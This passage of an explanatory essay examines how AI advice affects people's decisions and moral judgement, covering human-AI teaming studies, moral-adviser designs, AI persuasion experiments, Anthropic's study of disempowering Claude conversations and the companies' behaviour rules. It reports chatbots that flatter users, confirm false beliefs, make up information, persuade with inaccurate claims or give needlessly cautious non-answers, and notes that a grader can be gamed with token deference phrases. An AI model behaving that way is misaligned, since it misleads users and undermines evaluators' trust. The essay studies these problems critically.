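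Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI affects people's willingness to withhold an answer, not their ability to. Judging whether one knows enough to answer is a form of metacognition, which Johnson and colleagues consider central to wisdom. When an AI is available, a person also has to judge whether it has enough information to answer, much as the cardiologist Daphne judged whether her junior colleague knew enough. A participant could have wondered how a system trained mainly on text would get the colour of a cartoon turtle right.

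In the care decision, an AI may not know whether the father would settle in a particular home. Saying so is useful, because it could prompt his daughter to arrange a trial stay. If the AI confidently tells her that the home would suit him, she may book a permanent place instead.

### When two are worse than one

In theory, keeping a person in charge of an AI should combine their strengths, because each can make up for the other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined how often this happens by pooling 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

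Hedges' *g* measures the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54).

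One of the experiments used the same design to test several tasks. People working alone recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people using the AI reached only 69%. In classifying bird images, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analysed, so the results depended heavily on how well people judged when to trust the AI.

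Most of those systems were older classifiers, which sort items into categories, and the experiments came before today's language models. An update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. It found the same pattern, with people and AI together showing a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever of the two did better alone. The loss is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

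If the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzles were right 95% of the time, people with access to it would average only 69%, partly because they often didn't open it. Based on the first experiment's figures, people with the chatbot would do better than both people alone and the chatbot alone only if it were right between 36% and 52% of the time. If it were less reliable, they would do better without it, and if it were more reliable, they would do better to copy all its answers. For people given payment and feedback, the range is 53% to 71%. More careful users can therefore improve on a more reliable chatbot, but even they would score lower than the chatbot alone if it were right more than 71% of the time.

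### A person with something to add

These results count against adding a person to the decision as a formality. Suppose a travel website uses the AI that classifies 73% of hotel reviews correctly, and hires a moderator to confirm each verdict. If she confirms them all, accuracy stays at 73%, and customers wrongly believe that a person has judged every review. If she overrules the AI whenever she disagrees, accuracy may fall to about 69%, as in the experiment. She improves the decisions only if she has information the AI lacks or can recognise the cases it gets wrong.

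Lower average performance can be worth accepting. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a few rare errors may do more harm than many common ones, so a person who prevents them could be worth including even if she makes more small mistakes. But she has to be able to catch the rare errors, and the experiments with chatbots that are sometimes wrong offer little reason to assume that she will. The same is true of a reviewer required by law.

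*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 paper about research with AI, similarly rejects keeping a human "ceremonially 'in the loop'". It recommends working out whether the person or the AI is better at each task, what information each has that the other lacks, and when each should form a judgement before seeing the other's. The 2026 update gives some support to dividing the work. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

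Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had not told participants how their decisions turned out. When participants received this feedback along with explanations from the AI, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone. When they received explanations without feedback, the two together tended to do worse than the better of them alone. Unless people can learn from experience when the AI's explanations are reliable, an explanation may persuade them without helping them judge the answer.

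The daughter and the AI can divide the work of the care decision. The AI can compare fees and inspection reports for forty homes, while the daughter visits two or three with her father and watches how he responds. She could also write down what matters most to him before she reads the AI's recommendation, so that she has her own view to compare with it.

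## A moral adviser that answers or asks questions

Suppose the daughter promised her father ten years ago that she would never put him in a home, and he remembers it. An AI can compare care homes and she can visit them, but neither will settle whether she may break that promise. Philosophers have designed two kinds of AI for questions like this. The first works out which option fits the user's own principles and tells her. The second questions her reasons and leaves the conclusion to her. Both designs are older than ChatGPT, but anyone can now ask a chatbot to do either.

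### An adviser that applies her principles

People often fall short of their own moral standards because they lack time or information. Someone who cares about the environment may drop a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software to help people meet their own standards. They model it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer would give everybody the same verdict, but the artificial adviser would start from each user's own values, so its advice would always have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

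To advise on the promise, the software would first need the daughter's principles. She could state them, choose a ready-made set (Giubilini and Savulescu imagine one prepared by Catholic experts), or answer questions about other cases so that the software could infer them. Suppose it concludes that she puts preventing serious harm first, keeping promises second and saving money third. It then gathers the facts, such as her father's medical history, the chance of another fall and the cost of a live-in carer, and ranks the options by how well they meet her principles. A live-in carer might come first, because it would prevent most of the harm and keep the promise, with a care home second and no change last. She can accept the ranking or ignore it.

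Giubilini and Savulescu also want a panel of moral experts to build "moral filters" into the software, so that it would not advise a user to kill or steal, whatever principles the user had entered. They admit that this would make the software useless in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, but they point out that users would then be no worse off than without it.

The design works best when the user lacks only facts. Giubilini and Savulescu mention an app from the Humane Eating Project in the United States that finds restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food. Its users already know what they value and only need to find a restaurant. But the daughter may not know how much a ten-year-old promise should count against the risk of a broken hip, and the ranking depends on that.

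Another difficulty is that she feels guilty when she thinks of breaking the promise, and the guilt could be a bias or a sign that the promise still binds her. Giubilini and Savulescu treat emotions mainly as shortcuts that save people from long calculations and draw attention to what matters in a situation. In their view, software could do both with less prejudice, but they concede that it could not supply the feeling of approval with which, on some theories, people endorse a moral judgement.

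### An assistant that questions her reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) object that this adviser leaves its user too passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject the result. She need not understand how her values lead to it, so if the software stopped working, she might judge little better than before. It would also recommend whatever fitted her values without encouraging her to question them.

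In Lara and Deckers's own design, the user answers first and the assistant tests the answer, as Socrates does in Plato's dialogues. Suppose the daughter begins with "I should move him, because he isn't safe at home." The assistant has six functions, and each would produce a different kind of question.

| Function | A question for the daughter |
|---|---|
| Checking the facts | What evidence do you have that he would fall less often in a home? |
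| Clarifying concepts | What do you mean by "safe"? |
| Testing the logic | You would expect your brother to keep a promise like this. Why are you an exception? |
| Comparing her view with others | Many people think a promise to a parent is especially binding. Why do you disagree? |
| Noticing her condition | You slept four hours last night. Is this a good time to decide? |
| Carrying out the decision | If you do move him, how will you tell him? |

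Both designs help the daughter with the facts and leave the final choice to her. They differ in who weighs her principles to reach a conclusion about her father. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser does this for her, while Lara and Deckers' assistant makes her do it and points out mistakes.

Simple tools of the second kind existed before either paper. One was a multimedia program about Dax Cowart, a badly burned accident victim who asked his doctors to stop treating him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. Every so often it asked the user whether the doctors should let Cowart die, then presented another perspective that might change the user's mind.

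Giubilini and Savulescu answer the charge of passivity by noting that their adviser would sometimes recommend something its user finds hard to accept. A utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most good overall, might learn that she ought to give half her income to charity. She could then give a third instead, revise her principles or abandon utilitarianism. Philosophers call the goal of such adjustments reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles fit her judgements about particular cases. A surprising recommendation can therefore make someone think as hard as a question would.

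But she has to be surprised, and to care enough to work out why. Lara and Deckers note that Savulescu himself, in an earlier paper with Hannah Maslen, recognised that such a machine might encourage deference instead of deeper reflection. Participants in experiments by Shaw and Nave showed similar deference when they consulted a chatbot about a puzzle, adopting most of its wrong answers. The daughter might resist a verdict that offends her more readily than a wrong answer to a puzzle, but she would probably give less scrutiny to a verdict that suits her, such as permission to break the promise.

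Lara and Deckers' assistant has a different weakness. They want it to have no ethical viewpoint of its own, but also to press users for an ultimate criterion that makes all their judgements coherent. The daughter may believe that promises and harm both matter and that no deeper principle ranks them. Many moral philosophers agree with her, but the assistant would treat her view as a gap in her reasoning. Someone also has to decide which facts it checks and which common opinions it mentions.

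An assistant could also be too neutral to be useful. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers in the United States about chatbots. None thought that the models of the time could reliably help with serious critical thinking. They complained that the chatbots avoided taking positions, abandoned the ones they did take at the first objection, and never asked "what do you think?" Several wanted a model that would attack their ideas. Developers have since had more than two years to make chatbots more inquisitive, but an assistant designed to be neutral would still avoid taking positions.

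One way round this is to have several assistants whose commitments are stated openly. *AI Moral Enhancement* proposes a set of AI interlocutors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. The daughter could discuss her promise with, say, a Confucian assistant and a Stoic one, knowing which tradition informed each one's views.

### Can a machine notice what matters?

Lara and Deckers also reject a third design, in which people obey a machine that makes moral decisions for them. They argue partly that computers cannot make such decisions. They imagine a man, Geoff, who finds some unfamiliar creatures that look like mussels on a beach. He gets ready to boil them, and then they say "cook me". Geoff might be so moved that he changes his mind. Lara and Deckers argue that a computer can only apply criteria that someone specified in advance, so it would advise him to treat the creatures as mussels.

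This argument is now outdated as a claim about what computers can detect. A language model doesn't work from a fixed list of relevant facts, and a current one would certainly flag talking shellfish. Lara and Deckers' deeper claim is that moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity, which they think no machine has. Even if they are right, the daughter could learn something from a machine that feels nothing, as long as she judges for herself what it points out.

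### Taking a moral answer on trust

If the daughter follows the adviser's ranking, she may well do the right thing. Many philosophers think something would still be missing, because she would be accepting a moral judgement on the adviser's word without grasping the reasons for it. This is called moral deference. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa discusses the case of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but comes to see that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she takes her view from someone else. Few people would find it odd if Eleanor relied on someone else's view about the weather, so critics of moral deference have to explain why morality is different.

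Alison Hills's influential explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) depends on the difference between knowing that something is wrong and understanding why. For Hills, understanding why means having a set of abilities, which include following and giving moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions for oneself. If a reliable adviser tells the daughter that it would be wrong to break her promise, she may then know that it is wrong, but believing the adviser does not give her those abilities.

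Without the reasons behind the verdict, she won't be able to tell whether it still holds if her father's health gets worse. She also can't explain it to him or to her brother. And if she keeps the promise only because the adviser told her to, she isn't acting on the reasons that make it right, such as her father's trust in her. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and Sarah McGrath both argued in 2009 that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. Hills also links understanding to virtue. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her description of the virtuous person as "her own moral compass", in contrast to someone who merely has access to one.

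Hills's survey of the debate, *Moral Testimony* (2013), covers two other explanations, that there is no moral knowledge to pass on and that it exists but testimony cannot transmit it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, describe an argument by the philosopher Fileva (2023) that concerns the community more than the individual. Fileva argues that people share a duty to work out how to live, and that those who always defer take advantage of everyone else's effort. They also leave the community's moral authorities, such as priests, parents and philosophers, with fewer people to catch their mistakes.

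Landes and colleagues use these arguments to distinguish "authority machines", whose advice people are meant to take at face value, from "inspiration machines", which help people see something for themselves. The difference depends on whether the user treats the output as something to examine, not on whether it is phrased as a question. "Are you sure you want the steak?" can work as an order, while a statement such as "you are treating a promise to your father as weaker than a promise to a stranger" can start someone thinking. A designer therefore has to get users to trust the machine enough that they don't ignore it, but not so much that they stop thinking.

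An inspiration machine can also be useful when it is wrong. In another of their examples, a biologist's colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. She doesn't have to trust him, because she can check the statistics herself.

### Replies to the case against deference

*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is valuable and that testimony gives people knowledge at best, not understanding, but it denies that they would understand more if they ignored reliable testimony. If the daughter learns that the promise still binds her, she can go on to ask why, and she will know which conclusion her reasons should support. On this view, deference is often less than ideal but not bad. But the Turkish students with the plain chatbot could also have worked out why its answers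 were right, and most apparently didn't.

Another reply, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If so, a person who usually judges well doesn't lose her understanding by asking for help with one hard case. But this view offers designers of AI advisers little reassurance, because an explanation may be a poor substitute for having looked after a dying parent or broken a serious promise.

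The strongest reply is that the father has to live with the result, while the arguments about understanding, worthy action and virtue concern what deference does to the daughter. Suppose that, for a hundred families in this position, an adviser would reach the right decision in ninety cases and the daughters on their own in seventy. If all the daughters insist on judging for themselves, twenty more fathers end up with the wrong decision. Their daughters' moral growth seems a poor justification to offer those twenty men. It also isn't clear that a daughter who defers acts from a worse motive, since she may defer because she cares more about her father than about working out the answer herself.

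This reply succeeds if she has good reason to think the adviser is more reliable than she is. She could have good reason to think so about the risk of a fall, because researchers can compare predictions with what happened. Nobody can compile a similar record on whether promises like hers still bind, since people would first have to agree on the right answers. She could test the adviser on cases where she is confident, but it might agree with her about those and still be wrong about this one.

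Her father may also care who decides. *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy* (Lillehammer, 2014) argues that there is no distinctive puzzle about moral testimony, and that its legitimacy is as much a moral or political question as one about knowledge. Her father might forgive her for an honest mistake and still resent a correct decision she took from a machine. His likely resentment is a reason for her not to defer, but a weaker one when a mistake could kill him.

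She can avoid part of the conflict by deferring to the AI on his risk of falling and judging for herself how much the promise counts against that risk. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser could help her do this if it showed her how the ranking changes as she gives the promise more or less weight.

### Losing practice at moral judgement

One decision will have little effect on the daughter's moral abilities, but Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, in *AI and Phronesis* (2022), worry about what happens when people hand over many. They argue that there would still be something to fear from AI even if its decisions became fairer than human ones. Following Aristotle, they hold that people live well partly by exercising the capacities that make them human, including practical wisdom, which depends on practice. A judge who follows sentencing guidelines exercises less judgement, as does a manager whose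 software screens job applicants. As AI makes more of these decisions, people have fewer chances to develop their judgement or keep it up.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor described the same danger in 2015 and called it moral deskilling. In her account, as Landes and colleagues present it, people become good moral agents through repeated practice under the right conditions, and every serious moral theory requires this practice. Even someone who follows a simple rule such as "never treat people merely as a means" has to notice when she is about to break it. People who lose one skill to a machine often gain another, as drivers who forget how to read maps get better at using navigation apps. Vallor thinks that no such gain can make up for the loss of moral skill. Map-reading is valuable because it gets people where they are going, but a person who could be just and compassionate only with a machine's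 help would be diminished, however well she behaved.

Eisikovits and Feldman themselves raise the main objection that if human judgement has treated some people unfairly, perhaps the virtuous course is to hand decisions over to algorithms once the algorithms do better. They call this objection important and powerful. They reply that people value their ability to judge as well as good outcomes, so society should at least debate openly whether to trade that ability for better outcomes. They add that practising judgement in one area may support it in others, so losing it in one area could weaken it elsewhere.

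Moral deskilling is so far a prediction. Researchers disagree about whether AI has made doctors any worse at finding polyps, which are easy to count, and moral skill is much harder to measure. People who hand some decisions to AI would also still have many other occasions to use moral skill. A manager who no longer reads applications still has to tell people that they didn't get the job, and may have more time to do it kindly.

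The second reply is that people can use a superior adviser without giving up practice. If the daughter forms her own view of the promise first, comparing it with the adviser's would exercise her judgement. But she still has to decide what to do if they still disagree. If she always follows the adviser, her reasoning never affects her father, and she may stop bothering with it. If she always follows her own view, he benefits from the more reliable adviser only when it persuades her.

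Lara and Deckers' assistant looks safer if deskilling is the main worry, and Landes and colleagues prefer it for that reason. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, goes further, arguing that AI can do better than human teachers at improving people morally only if it strengthens people's ability to decide for themselves. That depends on whether a person who answers an AI's questions really decides for herself.

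### Whether an assistant can steer by asking

Advice can change moral views. Other researchers cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) as evidence that chatbots can shift people's moral stance. Some of the best evidence of how strongly a chatbot can influence opinion comes from politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people.

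In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

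The AI systems seem to have beaten the debaters by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims was closely correlated with how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

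Hackenburg and colleagues instructed every AI in the policy experiments to persuade by supplying information, so they did not test one that only asks questions. If an AI's influence depends on the number of claims it makes, one that only asks questions should have less, because a question like "what do you mean by 'safe'?" contains no claim. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, which gives facts, estimates and reasons, would be closer to the AI systems in the experiments.

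There are several reasons not to rely on this. Lara and Deckers' assistant would supply evidence, point out contradictions and report what other people think, so it would make plenty of claims. An AI can also persuade people with few claims, since the one that made only 12 per conversation still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. And in 71% of the human persuaders' conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. The AI systems moved opinions 6 points more than these persuaders did, which suggests that the persuaders still moved them by roughly 7 points. The experiment did not separate questions from stories, so we can't tell how much of that shift came from questions.

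Lara and Deckers predict that their assistant would influence people more than any human adviser, and they welcome its persuasiveness. They expect this influence partly because people would trust the assistant's logic and partly because they would feel proud of making their own decision. That pride could also hide the assistant's influence. A daughter who rejects a recommendation to move her father knows what she has rejected, but if the assistant instead keeps asking about his falls, she may later remember the whole argument for moving him as her own.

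Researchers could test for this by giving two groups the same dilemma and an assistant that can only ask questions. They would secretly instruct the assistant to favour a different conclusion in each group. If the groups reached different conclusions, the questions must have steered them. The researchers could then ask participants how much the assistant had influenced them, to see whether they had noticed.

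Most of the influence in the policy experiments faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human conversations. A voter persuaded in March may have changed her mind back by an autumn election, but the daughter would act on her conclusion within weeks, and selling her father's house would be hard to reverse. She can protect herself a little by asking the assistant to question the opposite conclusion just as hard, or by having her brother talk to it separately and comparing what it asked each of them.

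## Chatbots in everyday decisions and the rules their makers set

Many people ask a general chatbot for help with a family decision. Its makers did not build it as a moral adviser or a Socratic assistant, so whether it gives a verdict, asks questions or writes the next message depends largely on its training and on what the person requests. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of real conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort what people believed, valued or did. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was examining its own product, though outsiders could hardly have obtained the data.

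### Three kinds of distortion

Suppose a wife asks Claude, after a bad month with her husband, whether he is manipulating her. If Claude has heard only her side and agrees without question, she may come to believe something false about him. If it tells her to put protecting herself ahead of talking to him, it may push aside something she cares about more. If it writes an angry message and she sends it unchanged, she may later regret doing something she would not have done alone. Sharma and colleagues call these three risks reality distortion, value judgement distortion and action distortion. Anthropic's summary of their study uses a similar example. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

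By this definition, losing a skill to a machine disempowers a person only if she needs the skill to see her situation accurately, know what she cares about or act on it. Sharma and colleagues also don't object to deference in itself, unlike philosophers who think there is something wrong with taking moral judgements on trust.

The researchers randomly sampled about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as most requests for coding help, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these for all three kinds of distortion, from none to severe.

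For beliefs, the rating depends on what Claude did. Going along with a questionable belief counts as moderate, and confirming a delusion or making up information counts as severe. For value judgements and actions, the rating depends mostly on how much of the judgement or decision the person left to Claude. Someone who regularly asks Claude whether she is a good person would get a moderate rating, or a severe one if she says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance. The table shows how often each rating occurred.

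| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Distortion of beliefs was the most common severe problem, but distortion of actions was the most common at lower levels of severity. About 13,000 conversations, or roughly 1 in 114, were rated moderate or severe for distortion of actions. In the most frequent pattern, Claude wrote complete scripts for personal matters. Some people asked what to say to a romantic interest through 50 or 100 exchanges, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying.

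Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with around 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The beliefs Claude most often risked distorting were about what someone else thought or felt, and it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side.

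People asked Claude "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", Claude answered, and they seldom argued with the reply. Anthropic stresses that Claude was not pushing them in a direction of its own. Conversations were more likely to get a high rating when the person seemed to be in distress, was attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 conversation in 300.

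### Harm that a transcript cannot show

These ratings measure the potential for distortion. A transcript may show that the wife asked for a message and that Claude wrote one, but usually not whether she sent it, whether it said what she meant, or what she would have written herself, which might have been worse. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't track her from one to the next. They also couldn't see her values, which is why they measured how much she delegated. A woman who let Claude make a decision and was glad of it for years would get the same rating as one who regretted it. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, where the patient's dependence creates a potential for harm and the doctor's conduct determines whether any follows.

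They did search the more serious cases for signs that the conversation had affected what people believed or did. In 0.048% of all conversations, a person appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for instance by confronting supposed conspirators or ending a relationship. In 0.018%, a person had acted on Claude's words and then typically expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". These were about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe for beliefs and about a fiftieth of those rated moderate or severe for actions. The researchers found no such case for value judgements. They think the figures are probably too low, since someone whose marriage has suffered because of a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

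The ratings contain errors. When the researchers compared them with a person's ratings of 50 conversations, Opus 4.5 chose exactly the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is accurate enough for a rough picture, but not for measuring rare events. Severe distortion of beliefs, at 0.076%, corresponds to about 1,140 conversations out of the 110,000 that Opus rated. If Opus had wrongly given a severe rating to just 1 in 200 of those it rated, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and 50 conversations are too few to reliably detect an error that rare. In a separate test, the first filter made the opposite error, throwing out about 12% of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

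Experiments can give more direct evidence of harm, because they compare people who had an AI's advice with people who didn't. Sharma and colleagues mention work by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that talking to sycophantic AI, which flatters users or agrees with them too readily, made people in real conflicts with others less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), whose title reports that people readily follow personal advice from AI "but it does not improve their well-being". The first result makes it more plausible that agreeing with an angry spouse does harm, and the second weakens the reply that people who delegate are better off, though neither shows that the conversations in Anthropic's sample did harm.

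### Small rates and many conversations

Sharma and colleagues point out that at a rate of 1 in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. With the same number of conversations, about 880,000 a day would have moderate or severe potential to distort someone's actions. The 100 million is a round number chosen for illustration, and Claude's rates may not hold for other chatbots, which behave differently and have different users.

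A rate per conversation also differs from a rate per person. Someone who talks to Claude five times a day has about 1,800 conversations a year, and if severe distortion of beliefs were equally likely in every conversation, they would have roughly a 75% chance of experiencing it at least once that year. The likelihood almost certainly varies, because Anthropic reports that the patterns mostly involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on emotionally charged decisions. A small number of people may therefore account for a large share of the total. Their risk would then be much higher than average, and most other people's much lower, but a study of separate conversations can't show how many people are in each group.

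The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most clearly from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise began around the time Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a change of model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. People talked more about personal topics over the year, but the share also rose within those topics.

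The increase may partly reflect a change in who gives feedback. As models improve, fewer people complain about faulty answers, so personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. People may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles. The researchers cannot separate these explanations. Only this greater openness and a real change in Claude's behaviour would mean that more people are at risk.

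### Ratings before and after acting

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to conversations in general, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's words against their own values. But people who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated their conversations favourably.

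The data only partly support the conclusion that people like such advice when they get it and dislike it once they have tried it. The researchers identified misguided actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are less likely to press thumbs up. A woman who sent Claude's message and was pleased with how it went would not have been included in this group. The low ratings therefore don't show how often people regret acting on Claude's advice. The evidence on value judgements is weaker still, because the researchers never found a clear example to check their classifier against.

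The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative, because that measure did not depend on regret. A man who believes his colleagues are spying on him has every reason to be grateful when Claude "confirms" it. His satisfaction doesn't show whether the advice was good, which is a problem for any rule that relies on users' approval.

### Two companies' rules

Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both publish long documents on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and conduct the company intends for Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and be wary of promoting its own views. One reason is that Claude could affect a whole society by nudging people towards its opinions, whereas a friend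 who did the same would affect only a few people.

Askell and colleagues accept people relying on Claude when those people would endorse it on reflection. Somebody who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. But if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, Claude should help her do that. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be frank, and they count needless caution and moralising as failures.

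OpenAI puts more emphasis on the user's control over the tool. Its *Model Spec* (2025) includes a general principle of maximising users' autonomy and their ability to use the assistant as they see fit, as far as this is safe and feasible. The document's chain of command puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on the model, then those of the user. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that its models should not pursue this goal on their own initiative, out of respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

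OpenAI's idea of autonomy involves more than following instructions. In February 2025 it added principles under the heading "Seek the truth together". Under these, the assistant should help people make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda, and should question assumptions and offer criticism where that would help. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a section added in October 2025, "Respect real-world ties", discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. Its examples include relationship advice. OpenAI gave this section the highest level of authority, so neither a business nor a user can switch it off. The latest revision listed in the notes, from August 2026, clarifies among other things how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises.

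OpenAI and Anthropic would agree about most conversations. They differ more over a person who has her chatbot settle every family question, from where to spend Christmas to whether her son should change schools, but is neither lonely nor attached to it. OpenAI's section on real-world ties is mainly about isolation and emotional reliance, so it doesn't clearly cover her, and she is using the tool as she wants to. Anthropic's test applies to her directly, because it depends on whether she would approve of handing over so much if she thought about it. OpenAI's general aim of helping people make their own decisions could raise the same concern, but ChatGPT would have to weigh that concern against her plain instructions.

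### "Tell me whether to leave my husband"

Suppose the wife from the earlier example writes that her husband has started checking her phone and no longer wants her sister in the house. She is exhausted and asks the chatbot to tell her whether to leave him.

A chatbot could reply that he is controlling and that she should go. Sharma and colleagues found such replies in their sample, including "you must leave". This is the answer she asked for, and it might be right, but the chatbot has only two facts about a marriage of perhaps twelve years. She hasn't said why he checks the phone, whether he has ever frightened her or what happened with the sister. By Anthropic's rules, the reply promotes the chatbot's own view too quickly, and by OpenAI's, it treats an unsupported premise as settled.

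The chatbot could also reply that only she can decide. That wouldn't help her decide, though it may look safe because both companies want the decision to be hers. Askell and colleagues would count the reply as needless caution, and it would not meet OpenAI's aim that the chatbot question assumptions and offer criticism. Philosophers interviewed by Ye and colleagues made much the same complaint about chatbots.

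A better reply would be frank about what she has described and acknowledge how little she has said. It might tell her that checking a partner's phone and keeping her from her family can be signs of control, and that she should take them seriously. It would ask whether she is afraid of him. It might then ask what she has already said to him, what would have to change for her to want to stay, and whether she could talk to her sister. Both texts support this kind of answer. Neither bans opinions outright, so if she described the marriage at length and still wanted one, the chatbot could say whether her account seemed to favor staying or leaving, and what might change that assessment.

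If she says that he hit her last night, the chatbot should tell her how to get somewhere safe and whom to call, and leave the questions about what she wants from marriage for later. Sharma and colleagues hold that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment.

It is hard to test whether a model gives the better reply, because a model can easily add phrases that seem to respect her judgement. In another part of their study, Sharma and colleagues used an AI grader to assess whether replies supported disempowerment. They found that it sometimes passed one reply and failed another with identical advice, only because the first included a phrase such as "but you know best". "You should leave him, but you know best" is still a verdict based on two facts. Training a model to satisfy this grader might mainly teach it to add such phrases.

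### Reliance a person would endorse

Anthropic's standard is useful because it can give different people different answers. A fixed rule for or against reliance would be wrong for either someone who is happy never to write her own code or someone studying for a coding exam. The standard also avoids relying on the user's first impulse, which helps if thumbs-up ratings are as poor a guide as Anthropic's data suggest.

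But during a conversation, the model usually has to apply it. The wife has not reflected on how far she wants to rely on Claude, and may never do so. Claude has to guess what she would think if she did, from a few paragraphs written on a bad evening. Its guess will depend on what Anthropic has taught it about which kinds of dependence are healthy, so the company's view can decide the matter while seeming to be hers. A short question would help, such as "Do you want my opinion, or would you rather work through it?", since the answer would at least come from her.

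Months of conversation may have changed her judgement, which is a harder problem for any test of approval on reflection. If she now believes she is bad at reading people and Claude is good at it, she will sincerely endorse her reliance. The people in Anthropic's study who had taken up false beliefs and still gave high ratings were in a similar position.

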